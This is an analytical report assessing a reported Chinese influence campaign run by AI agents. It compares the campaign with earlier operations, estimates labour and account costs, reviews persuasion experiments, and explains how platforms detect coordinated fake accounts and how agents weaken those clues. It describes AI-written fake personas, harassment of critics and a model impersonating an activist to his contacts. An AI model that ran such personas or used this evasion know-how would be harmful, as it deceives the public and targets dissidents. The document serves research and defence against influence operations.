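If the officials were right, the campaign was new mainly because software ran the accounts day to day. Chinese operators had already been creating fake American personas, posting in bulk and using AI to write comments. The table compares the campaign with Spamouflage and with four operations that OpenAI exposed in 2025 and 2026: Nine-emdash Line, the police "cyber special operations", Data Center Bandwagon, and Tech and Tariffs.

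| | Spamouflage | AI-assisted operations, 2025–2026 | Reported Chinese agent campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Teams in several parts of China, posting prepared text; total staff not disclosed | 300 police operators in one province, by one user's account; other teams' size not disclosed | Little human involvement, for all the campaigns; number of staff not disclosed |
| Models | None at first; ChatGPT for some comments and code by 2024 | ChatGPT; trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 by police teams | Chinese open-weight models, for all the campaigns; which one not disclosed |
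| Platforms | More than 50 platforms and forums | More than 300 foreign platforms for the police; X and a few others for the rest | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, for all the campaigns; China's share not disclosed |
| Audience | Chinese speakers abroad, later also American voters | Japanese, Filipinos, Americans, Taiwanese, Chinese people abroad | Not disclosed |
| Message | Praise for China; attacks on exiles, protesters and the United States | Attacks on Takaichi, Marcos, dissidents, data centres and US tariffs | Politics and current events, for all the campaigns; China's messages not disclosed |
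| Evidence | Published accounts and posts; attribution to people linked to Chinese police | An AI company's records, partly matched with public posts | Unnamed US officials and researchers; accounts and posts not disclosed |

The claims that the campaign was new are all about its method. People outside the investigation don't know its audience or message, so they can't tell whether it addressed new people or told them anything new.

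### Automation of every stage

Agents reportedly handled every stage of the campaign, which they are not known to have done in any earlier Chinese operation. In those operations, staff asked a chatbot for a batch of comments and then decided which account should post what, a decision that an agent makes itself.

The possible advance in the Chinese campaign is that agents moved from one stage to the next by themselves. Software for the separate stages already existed. Anthropic describes the Malaysian platform, whose fake news site dates from May 2026, as "spanning the full influence-operations chain". But an operator with a tool for every stage can still need staff to decide when to use each one.

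Chinese contractors were already close to using AI agents. The Data Center Bandwagon team had requested code for managing accounts, and connecting a model to that code would have produced a simple agent.

The claim is weakest when it comes to opening accounts. Two Six Technologies found that pro-China and pro-Russia operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns instead of creating new ones. It suggested that the operators lacked the skill to have agents open accounts, or that X's defences were good enough to stop them.

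However, the company's method leaves out "deep cover" accounts, which post only about another country's politics and never mention China, and burner accounts, which an operator uses for a single narrative and then abandons. An agent posing as an ordinary voter in Ohio could easily be using a deep cover account, so the company's totals might leave out the accounts that matter here.

Meta also doubted full automation. In August 2026, it still thought that human, technical and organizational bottlenecks were holding back hostile groups, much as they hold back legitimate businesses that adopt AI. That view is more consistent with the weaker version of the officials' claim, that agents did nearly everything, than with the version that they did everything.

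### Speed and scale

According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials said the campaigns used AI to reach a scale that real users could not achieve organically. A scripted bot network could already have exceeded that organic scale in 2019, so this alone does not make the campaigns new.

The claim of unprecedented speed was not new either. In August 2025, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters that operators could now work "at a speed, at a scale that we've never seen before", Axios reported. Three months later, the Graphika report *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had sped up and expanded the production of influence campaigns.

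Two Six Technologies, by contrast, found that post volumes on X halved between 2024 and 2026. Both findings can be true because Sadek and Fulde-Hardy studied campaigns that used AI, while Two Six Technologies counted persistent pro-China and pro-Russia accounts whether or not they used AI. Some operators could have been producing much more while the rest cut back.

The agent campaigns may have used relatively few accounts. Press reports mention hundreds of agents across all the countries, whereas Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts when it took down Spamouflage in 2023. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one agent can run several accounts. The number of accounts each staff member can handle is a more useful measure.

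### How much labour could agents save?

As an illustration, suppose 300 people run 3,000 fake accounts, or ten each. None of the figures in this calculation comes from the Chinese agent campaign. The police user reported 300 operators for one province, and 3,000 is a round number in line with the "thousands" of accounts in the same reports.

If each account posts five times a day, each person has to produce 50 posts. In an eight-hour day, that leaves a little under ten minutes for each post to find a discussion, write something and publish it.

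If agents did the posting and ten people reviewed a sample, each person would be responsible for 300 accounts, thirty times as many as before. If the agents produced 15,000 posts a day and the reviewers read one in ten, at a minute per post, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day reading.

| Arrangement | People | Accounts per person | Posts a person reads before or after posting |
|---|---|---|---|
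| Staff write and post everything | 300 | 10 | All 15,000 |
| Agents post, staff read everything | 32 | 94 | All 15,000 |
| Agents post, staff read a sample | 10 | 300 | 1,500 |

An agency could keep most of the staff savings even if people checked every post. Reading them all would take 250 hours a day, or 32 people, so the agency could still cut its posting staff by almost 90 percent.

The model is cheap to use. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch price, 15,000 short replies a day would cost about $105. Losing accounts is a bigger problem. According to the police user, platforms removed almost 200 accounts from the operation against Takaichi within days. If a campaign with 3,000 accounts lost 200 a week, it would have to replace all of them every 15 weeks.

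An operator can buy replacement accounts. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to age them for later use. Meta reported them as a fraud case and did not connect them with China, but they show how large the supply can be. The operator would also need devices, internet connections and engineers. The engineers would probably cost more than people who paste comments.

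The calculation also treats all 300 people as if they only posted online, but the police teams did other work too. The OpenAI user described plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online. A posting agent would not replace those officers. Operators also forged US county court documents and submitted them to a social media platform to try to get content removed.

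Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, called these police operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Agents could help them run with fewer resources, but an agency that already employs 300 people might prefer to keep them and expand. If each person oversaw 300 accounts, the agency could run 90,000. Getting and keeping that many accounts would then limit the operation more than staffing would.

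### Accounts that behave more like people

Kyle Crichton was speaking about agents in general when he said they can blend in. Outsiders cannot check whether the Chinese accounts did so without published examples of their posts.

AI has made repeated text a weaker clue for investigators, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). It cites a study in which AI-generated election disinformation passed for human journalism in more than half of the cases tested. But varied text does not require an agent, since one person with a chatbot can produce fifty versions of a comment. Chinese operators were already requesting comments in bulk.

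Writing each post from scratch does not guarantee variety either. According to The Washington Times (2026), the campaign agents in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues wrote their posts this way, yet the posts were still conspicuously alike. The simulated ordinary users were also agents, so the experiment could not show whether the posts would have fooled people. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports that the researchers later repeated the experiment with 500 agents and got consistent results, but the larger simulation has the same limitation.

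Pro-China accounts were also starting to post more like people before the September reports. Two Six Technologies found that they had slowed their posting, used more English and less Chinese, and doubled the share of their original posts that included images. The company saw little sign of agents creating accounts, so people or ordinary scheduling software probably made many of these changes.

Detailed personas were not new either. In 2024, one Spamouflage persona was an anti-war activist with a history of depression. The GoLaxy documents describe a system for generating "resilient personas", according to a Lawfare podcast summary. Meta also found a Russian network whose invented analysts had matching AI-generated photographs, videos, biographies and research papers.

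An agent could hold conversations with strangers, which a person running ten accounts has little time to do. This is the most plausible way the Chinese accounts could have been more lifelike than their predecessors. It also creates a new risk for the operator, because a supposed schoolteacher who replies within a minute at four every morning does not look human. The operator would have to slow the agent's replies and stop them overnight.

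### A change in kind or a crude extension?

Edelson's claim of complete autonomy, reported in Ynet, comes closest to saying that the campaign was fundamentally different from earlier ones. US officials were more cautious but also considered the use of agents a milestone. Meta has called agentic AI "a qualitative shift", though it was describing a development its defences had to prepare for.

The argument for this view is mainly economic. An operation that relies on people to post can grow only by hiring. With agents, it needs only more accounts and computing power, so a small office can attempt what once took a police department. Other kinds of propaganda work provide some evidence for this. Anthropic found individual employees and contractors of Russian state media using Claude to produce as much as a team of trained editorial staff normally would. They used Claude as an assistant, so agents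 might increase output further.

Security researchers called the campaigns relatively crude, which supports the view that they were only a crude extension of earlier influence operations. The Express Tribune adds that they were considered significant because they showed that publicly available AI could automate work that had needed many people. Both judgements can be true, since an important technology can be crude at first. The open question is whether the September campaigns were early versions of something much better or just another way to produce spam.

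Earlier research gives some reason to expect the campaign to produce spam. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found what they call "AI slop" instead of the more sophisticated operations, capable of deceiving voters, that researchers anticipated when generative AI became widely available. The operators OpenAI caught typically added AI to the websites and fake accounts they already had, which also suggests continuity with earlier campaigns. These findings are not about the Chinese agent campaign, and they describe operations in which people still did much of the work.

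Better production might not make influence campaigns much more effective. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

There is a stronger case that the Chinese campaign extended earlier work. By early 2026, Chinese operators between them had thousands of fake accounts, open-weight models on their own machines, plans for lifelike personas and an interest in automating logins. Letting a model decide what each account should do was the next step, and officials described China as only experimenting with it. The economic argument could still prove right about later campaigns. It would apply to this one only if the agents had kept many accounts working for weeks with a handful of staff, and the numbers of accounts and staff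 are not public.

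## Did the campaign reach or persuade anyone?

The Jerusalem Post and The Express Tribune, in their accounts of the Times article, don't mention followers, views or shares for the Chinese campaign. The nearly 80,000 followers mentioned in the coverage belonged to Iranian accounts. US officials' comments about the campaigns' scale seem to refer to the volume of activity, and a campaign can publish a great deal and have almost no readers.

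Any judgement about the campaign's effect has to rest on comparison with similar operations. Most of those had small audiences, so it would be surprising if this one had a large audience. Some still did harm, because an operator can intimidate a critic or steer a conversation without changing many people's minds.

### What the numbers measure

Reports on influence operations often give one number as a sign of success, but the usual numbers measure quite different things.

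| Measure | What it counts | How an operator can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Profiles the operator controls | Buy more, including ones that do not work |
| Posts | Items those accounts publish | Have a model write more |
| Views | Times a platform displays a post | Have bots load the post |
| Followers | Accounts that subscribe to another account | Buy followers, or have the fake accounts follow one another |
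| Changed opinions | People who think differently because of the campaign | Bots cannot inflate this, though an operator can make false claims about it |

The numbers of accounts and posts measure the operator's effort. Fake accounts can inflate view and follower counts, so these don't reliably measure the audience. If 1,000 fake accounts all follow one another, each has 999 followers and the network has 999,000 in total, even if no real person reads its posts. Operators have also paid to inflate these counts. Spamouflage's Facebook Pages had about 560,000 followers, many of them apparently bought, and the Malaysian platform let its users order artificial views.

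To measure whether the posts changed opinions, researchers need to compare people who saw them with similar people who did not. This is difficult because platforms tend to show political posts to users who already like that kind of post, so the two groups probably disagreed before the campaign began. Researchers can solve this problem in an experiment by choosing at random who sees the posts, but they can't do that with a covert operation they discover months later.

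Public counts can also be too low. Platforms delete accounts before investigators find them, and people share screenshots that are not counted. AI chatbots are a newer way for false claims to spread uncounted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video with links to Russia that appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, and falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. The video's view count would not include people who read the accusation only in a chatbot's answer.

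### Why the account matters more than the text

In a Russian operation, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed came from an account with 827 followers and got 57.

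OpenAI concluded that the difference in views was more likely due to the size of each account's following than to the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording was not all the same. The larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers but about 2,600 times as many views, so follower counts do not explain the whole gap. Reposts or X's recommendations may account for the rest. Still, one prompt produced both a widely viewed post and one that hardly anyone saw, so the quality of the model can't have been decisive.

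Ben Nimmo reached a similar conclusion about an earlier group of operations, including some from China. He said that AI had not generally brought them more engagement, and that OpenAI had mostly disrupted them before they reached many real people (GBH, *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, 2025).

In September 2026, Anthropic found that most of the influence content it had discovered drew little or no authentic engagement. It rated eight of its nine cases on the Breakout Scale, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. State media had the widest authentic reach, through radio and global television channels that had audiences long before anyone there used Claude.

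These results may make AI-run operations look weaker than they are. Some of the figures are low because Anthropic banned several operators before they could build an audience. A Chinese operator running an open-weight model privately would have had more time to find readers.

Several operations got further by placing articles in real news outlets than by posting on social media. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day, yet its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. But some of its articles appeared on Argentine news sites, which put its rating at the low end of Category Four. A Russian operation in Africa had one Facebook Page with about 3,000 followers and three with almost none, but African news sites published its articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin",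 an academic who does not seem to exist.

An Iranian case from October 2026 shows the same contrast. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reports that the operators used seven invented journalists to get nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention.

Commenting is the easiest work for agents, so this record is discouraging for the Chinese campaign. Agents might get around the problem by replying to other people's popular posts, where an account can reach an audience without many followers of its own. The pro-Rudnev operation tried this by complaining about *Rolling Stone*'s coverage under the Argentine edition's posts about music, and one visible answer was "eh????". An agent would probably have chosen a more relevant discussion, but its reply would still have to compete with all the others.

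### What the persuasion experiments found

Recent experiments suggest that talking to language models can change people's political opinions. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, worked on both of the large studies described here.

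*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before three national elections. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Among the 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish participants, the models moved voters who had favoured the other side by around ten points.

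*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. It also compared conversations with a fixed message of about 200 words. With GPT-4o, the conversation moved opinions 2.9 percentage points (41 percent) further than the message did. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversational effect remained after a month.

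That comparison is especially relevant to agents because they can hold conversations. It also suggests that an agent that only posts would lose a good part of a model's persuasive power. But a 200-word message that a participant has agreed to read still gives the persuader a much better chance than an ordinary social media reply does.

The participants in these studies had volunteered and gave the model their attention for several minutes, and the researchers asked for their opinions immediately afterward. Someone scrolling past a stranger's reply hasn't volunteered to read it and may not finish it. Both studies also found that the models persuaded people largely by presenting facts and evidence, some of it false, and a reply has little room for that.

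Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people see an agent's replies and 1% of them answer. If each of those 1,000 people moved by 3.9 points, the average shift across all 100,000 would be 0.039 points. The response rate is invented, and the other 99,000 people might be influenced a little by what they read. But an operator would need a great many real conversations to reproduce the experimental result across a population.

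Covert agents also have some advantages over a laboratory model, since they can pose as a neighbour or a fellow party member and return to the same person for weeks. Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to those conditions when they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its users. According to a draft of their results, the comments were three to six times as successful as human ones at changing the minds of the people they answered. The researchers did not formally publish the study after users and moderators objected. The forum was also a favourable setting for persuasion, because people go there to ask for arguments against their own views.

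The operators linked to the People's Mojahedin went further still and had Claude impersonate an activist in conversations with people he knew. As far as Anthropic could tell, his contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Messages that seem to come from a trusted friend might be far more persuasive than a stranger's, but Anthropic does not report whether any of the contacts changed their minds. No published example suggests that the Chinese agents tried anything so personal.

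### Output, persuasion and virality

In October 2026, DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, distinguished between how AI helps propagandists produce more and the unsettled question of whether their campaigns influence public opinion. Her opening examples concern production. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Russia's Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. Both could have saved a lot of work without persuading any readers.

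*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, its AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators had therefore increased their output without losing quality, but their articles had not become more convincing.

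Persuasion may not always be the aim. Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026) summarizes DiResta's April essay in *TIME*, which argued that AI propagandists often want their material to go viral, and that people share it because it is shocking, funny or surreal, whether or not they believe it. By that standard, the Spamouflage video that mocked Biden and got 1.5 million views succeeded even if it changed no votes.

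The same standard would probably count against the September campaigns. A viral post is hard to hide, and the press accounts describe none from the Chinese agents. Agents that hold many small conversations would have a different purpose, and their success would be much harder for outsiders to see.

### Changing what people talk about

Researchers at Clemson University made the best recent measurement of an effect other than persuasion. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of them, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren. They tracked 11 false stories that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 had spread about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. The supposed purchases included a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

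The researchers could track the stories because they contained distinctive words. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the Russians did, and it is hard to repeat that story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers counted the posts on X that named Zelenskyy and compared the share containing the keyword before and after each story appeared. On average, each story took up about 8 percent of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the following week.

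This is a large effect for an invented purchase. But a keyword count includes the campaign's own accounts and people mocking or debunking the story, so it doesn't measure how many people believed it. The Russians also relied on influencers who already had followers in communities likely to welcome the stories. A Chinese operator with a few hundred new accounts would lack that advantage, even if its agents wrote well.

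Linvill thinks that changing the conversation can sometimes be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what they see online for what the public believes. Operators do try to create that impression. OpenAI thought the pro-Rudnev campaign was designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than actual engagement, and the Kenyan operator's batches of posts had a similar purpose. Judging by the Clemson figure, a campaign can fill a noticeable part of a discussion, so it is plausible that one could change the conversation. But the figure is not evidence that policymakers are misled. To establish that, researchers would have to show that officials misjudged public opinion, or acted differently, because of the posts.

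A false majority might also lead ordinary users to think their own view is unpopular and stop expressing it. Agents seem well suited to creating a false majority, because a dozen accounts that argue in different styles look more like a crowd than a dozen that post the same sentence. It is unknown whether the Chinese agents tried to do this.

### Harassment and distrust

The evidence of harm is stronger for harassment, where the intended audience may be one person. The police user in OpenAI's February report described a campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X. More than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments about the account, and the operators sent its owner terrorist images in private messages and filed false complaints. None of these tactics depended on persuading other readers. The fake accounts in Hui Bo's name instead made the real critic harder to find in a search.

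The effects on the victims are less certain, because the main evidence that dissidents fell silent is the police user's own reports. The pro-Taiwan account was still active at the end of November 2025. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how often the targets posted before and after an attack, and asking them the reasons for any change.

Agents could make such abuse cheaper and more personal, especially if they ran on models that no longer refused to write it. Given Chinese operators' history, that is a reason to worry about how they might use the technology, but press accounts of the September campaign do not mention harassment by the Chinese accounts.

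General distrust is the hardest harm to measure. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) warns that generative AI is creating a "crisis of authenticity and trust", which influence operations exploit and deepen. This is plausible because people who know that agents can pass for human have reason to doubt strangers online. But it is a broad assertion about society, and many other things have damaged trust in institutions and the media. Olejnik and colleagues recorded a fall in trust among simulated citizens, which isn't conclusive evidence about real people.

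Exaggerated reports about foreign bots could add to distrust. X found only about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting about American AI and energy policy, but a resident who complains about a data centre may now have to convince others that she isn't a bot. Publicity about the Chinese agent campaign could have a similar effect, even if hardly anyone read the campaign's posts.

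## Who can detect, attribute and stop such a campaign?

Only the operator sees the whole of an influence operation. AI companies, social media platforms, intelligence agencies and outside researchers each see part of it. When the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the company that developed it can't see how it is being used, but the social media platform can still see everything the accounts do on it.

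| Party | What it can see | What it loses if the model runs locally |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its own users' prompts, answers and account details | All of it |
| Platform | Posts, logins, devices, internet addresses | Nothing directly, but it may lose tips from AI companies |
| Intelligence agency | Intercepted messages, payments, sometimes the operator's computers | Records it might have obtained from an AI company |
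| Outside researchers | Public posts, profiles and websites | AI companies' published findings, which suggest where to look |

Tips from AI companies can help platforms find small networks. Meta found a Russian network behind a fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", after reviewing information from OpenAI. The network had only 24 accounts and Pages on Facebook and Instagram, with a few hundred followers in total, so Meta could easily have missed it. If the operators had used only a local model, OpenAI would have had nothing to pass on.

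An intelligence agency might be the only outsider able to observe a local model, by getting into the computer that runs it. But the agency can rarely publish what it finds without revealing how it got in.

### How platforms detect coordination

Investigators look for accounts that have more in common than chance would explain. Suppose two unconnected people each post five times a day, at random moments over 16 hours. Any one post has about a 1 percent chance of falling within a minute of a post by the other, so their posts would coincide once or twice a month. Two accounts whose posts coincide 30 times in a month probably have something in common.

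Accounts that post at the same time might simply share an interest in football, since thousands of people post at once when someone scores. Investigators therefore give more weight to rare overlaps, such as links to the same obscure website. They connect accounts that share an unusual number of these overlaps, look for tight clusters, and check whether the accounts in a cluster also share devices, internet addresses or payment details.

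Agents weaken some of these clues. In its work against fraud, Meta identifies automatically generated accounts partly by unpronounceable "Hindi" names made of repeated consonants. A language model could easily choose a plausible name, and it can also vary the wording and timing of posts.

Using AI to write posts can't hide everything around them, such as their timing. One network that Meta traced to Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its fake news sites, but a group of its accounts then posted identical messages within a very short time of each other, apparently using a script.

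### How well detection works

Meta found that every network of fake accounts in its August report used generative AI. Previously, the best-resourced operators used it occasionally. Meta still considers behavioural detection effective because it identified all these networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. It expects defenders to keep their advantage for some time, but probably not indefinitely.

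This evidence is limited because the report could not include networks that escaped detection. Meta does not publish the share of fake accounts it misses or the share of real users it wrongly flags. More hopefully, the agents in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues wrote conspicuously similar posts, which could make such campaigns easier to detect, though real operators may tell their agents to vary their posts.

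Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts belong to an operation, and the detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would find 9,000 fake accounts but also flag about 100,000 real people, so about one flagged account in twelve would be fake. Looking for clusters of linked accounts reduces these errors, because a real person who resembles a fake account in one respect is unlikely to share its devices and contacts too. Human review reduces them further but takes time.

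Removing a network may not stop its operators. Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign on Meta's platforms, suddenly went quiet in late January 2026. It returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary. Its operators also started several smaller campaigns in different styles. Meta thinks constant pressure lowers the quality and reach of such campaigns.

### What the platforms reported in 2026

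None of the case studies in Meta's August report is Chinese, though the company's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in March, included a China-linked network that targeted Taiwan. Since it began publishing these reports, Meta has disrupted 14 networks from China, compared with 53 from Russia and 41 from Iran. Each network counts once regardless of size, so the thousands of Spamouflage accounts removed in 2023 may add only one to China's total.

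The closest parallel to the agent campaigns in the August report is the Israeli influence-for-hire network mentioned earlier. It connected its accounts to an AI company's service, which wrote comments suited to each post. Its operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child" because clusters of automated accounts commented on a few main accounts to help them reach more people. Meta disrupted several networks experimenting with similar automation.

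TikTok publishes much larger numbers. It removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to SecurityLab's Russian-language *A Million Banned Bots a Day, and No Use* (2026). A separate US-based management group took over TikTok's American operations in January and now issues its own reports. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the group removed 14.6 million fake accounts in the second quarter and blocked the creation of another 64.8 million spam accounts. Both US figures were much higher than in the first quarter, which could mean that TikTok's detection had improved or that it was attracting more spam.

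Most of those accounts probably had nothing to do with politics. TikTok reports covert influence operations separately, and some involve few accounts. One network from Kazakhstan had six accounts but almost 493,000 followers, because its operators took over already popular pages, which they used to criticize US foreign policy. SecurityLab points out that these reports list countries, accounts, followers and methods, but do not make clear how many people saw the posts or how long the network went unnoticed. SecurityLab and Hutchinson do not mention a Chinese operation, but neither gives a full list of the networks TikTok removed.

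TikTok also planned to test a way to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, money or medicine, according to *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026).

Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists 147 YouTube channels linked to China that the company closed in January. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) adds two blogs, also linked to China, that Google closed in April. The blogs praised China in English and Chinese. The bulletins describe each case in a few lines, which show that Google acted but don't give outsiders enough detail to check the link to China.

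### What outside researchers can find

Researchers without access to platform data can still map a network from its public posts. In February 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank known for its hawkish views on China, described a pro-Beijing network on X, Tumblr, Blogspot, Quora and YouTube. It had six clusters, each with its own message and audience. The largest, with 151 accounts, addressed Americans. On one day, four of those accounts blamed President Trump for worsening the fentanyl crisis. The accounts had almost no followers.

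DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes another case, on Facebook. The network had started using AI-generated images, but it still attracted little attention from real Tibetans.

Researchers doing this kind of work are more likely to catch careless operators who repeat themselves. If agents wrote differently on each platform, researchers would find it harder to connect them from public posts alone and would depend more on platforms to share technical traces.

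### Evidence that would point to the Chinese state

An investigator has to show separately that the operators were Chinese, that they worked for a government body, and that someone senior ordered the campaign. Most public evidence bears only on whether the operators were Chinese.

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese in prompts, posts or app settings | The operator reads Chinese | An operator from Singapore or Malaysia, an emigrant, or a planted clue |
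| The same images or links as an older operation | The operators share material | Someone copied public posts |
| Shared devices or private servers | The same people ran both sets of accounts | Both rented from the same supplier |
| A contract, payment or internal order | A particular body commissioned the work | A forgery, or a company's exaggerated sales pitch |
| Named officials working on the accounts | A particular office ran them | Local officials acting without approval from Beijing |

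An August 2026 FDD brief on a network spreading claims about American biological laboratories relies mainly on clues from the top of this table. One TikTok user had set the app's language to Chinese, a YouTube channel had previously posted in simplified Chinese, and the network repeated material across platforms much as Spamouflage does. Together, these clues make a Chinese operator likely, but they do not show who employed the operator.

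Shared images can be equally ambiguous. Accounts from both "Tech and Tariffs" and "Nine-emdash Line" posted pictures of the Philippine president, but OpenAI judged this overlap insufficient to link the two operations. The police vocabulary in the "Tech and Tariffs" prompts is somewhat better evidence of who the operators worked for, because ordinary marketers have little reason to assess the "public opinion risk" of a protest. But a company that sells services to the police would use the same words.

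The US charges against 34 police officers are far more specific, naming the officers, their working group and the building in Beijing. No court has tested the charges, but outsiders know what the US government claims and what would disprove it.

Calling the September campaign "state-backed" would be justified if investigators had evidence of a contract, a payment, or messages between the operators and a government office. Chinese-language settings, activity during Beijing office hours, or the use of a Chinese model would not be enough, since the Iranian and Israeli operators also chose a Chinese model. To blame China's central leadership, investigators would need evidence that it ordered or approved the campaign, because a provincial police bureau can hire a contractor on its own.

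Agents may also make fewer of the careless mistakes that expose human operators. A person using X in Chinese can paste the wrong text into an English post. Software that submits only the model's English text is less likely to make that mistake. The operator's servers and payments would still be evidence, but outside researchers can rarely see them.

### Beijing's response

The Express Tribune's account of the Times article includes no Chinese reply. After OpenAI's February disclosures about the campaign against Takaichi, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quoted what appears to be an official Chinese response. The speaker said they were "not familiar with what you mentioned" and saw no basis for it. China's embassy in Washington responded similarly to OpenAI's June report.

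Neither statement addresses specific evidence, such as the odd hashtag that appeared in both the police user's reports and posts by real accounts. A general denial is weak evidence either way, because a government would probably issue one whether or not the accusation was true. Officials in Beijing also might not know what a provincial bureau had done.

### What US agencies can still do

The US government cut back much of its work on foreign influence in 2025. That February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared information with social media companies. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies'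 findings. Rubio and Gabbard accused these bodies of helping to suppress Americans' speech.

Intelligence agencies can still collect evidence abroad, and they reportedly helped investigate the agent campaigns. Prosecutors can still bring charges, although Bondi told them to use the criminal laws on unregistered foreign agents only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Companies can still give information to US law enforcement, as Meta did about the Iranian network described in its August report, according to Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026), a Greek account of an Axios story.

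The cuts probably did more damage to the government's ability to warn the public and the platforms. Before the 2024 election, three federal agencies jointly attributed fake videos about voting to Russia within days after they appeared. The claims about China's agents reached the public through unnamed officials in a newspaper. An agency that knows which accounts a local model is running has to tell the platform before the platform can act on that knowledge.

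### The November midterms

In mid-October, X suspended about 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026). The accounts posted about candidates and public figures from different political camps. X did not break the total down by country, as *X suspende más de 13 mil cuentas vinculadas a presuntas operaciones* (El Imparcial, 2026) notes, so China's share is unknown.

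A few days before the vote on 3 November, Graphika reported that Spamouflage was active again, with accounts on X posing as American voters, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). Both findings came from private companies, and neither is an official US assessment of Chinese activity around the election. Spamouflage was already impersonating American voters in 2024, so its return does not show that the AI agents reported in September were aimed at the midterms.

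### Account verification

Platforms could make fake accounts more expensive by requiring proof of identity. A phone number is weak proof, since one Russian network that Meta removed had registered with numbers from the countries where its personas supposedly lived. Operators can also avoid registration. The same network used some hijacked accounts, and another apparently bought some of its profiles from account farms.

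An identity document is harder to fake, but people would soon start selling verified accounts. If each account cost $20 and platforms removed 200 a week, an operator would spend $4,000 a week on replacements. That might ruin a small firm, but a police department with hundreds of staff could afford it.

The loss of privacy would heavily affect the people these operations attack. A Chinese dissident may post anonymously because the police visit relatives of critics they can identify. A platform that stored passports would hold a list of the people those police want to find, and a hacker or a corrupt employee could steal it. Many other people have good reasons to stay anonymous, including employees who report wrongdoing and victims of abuse.

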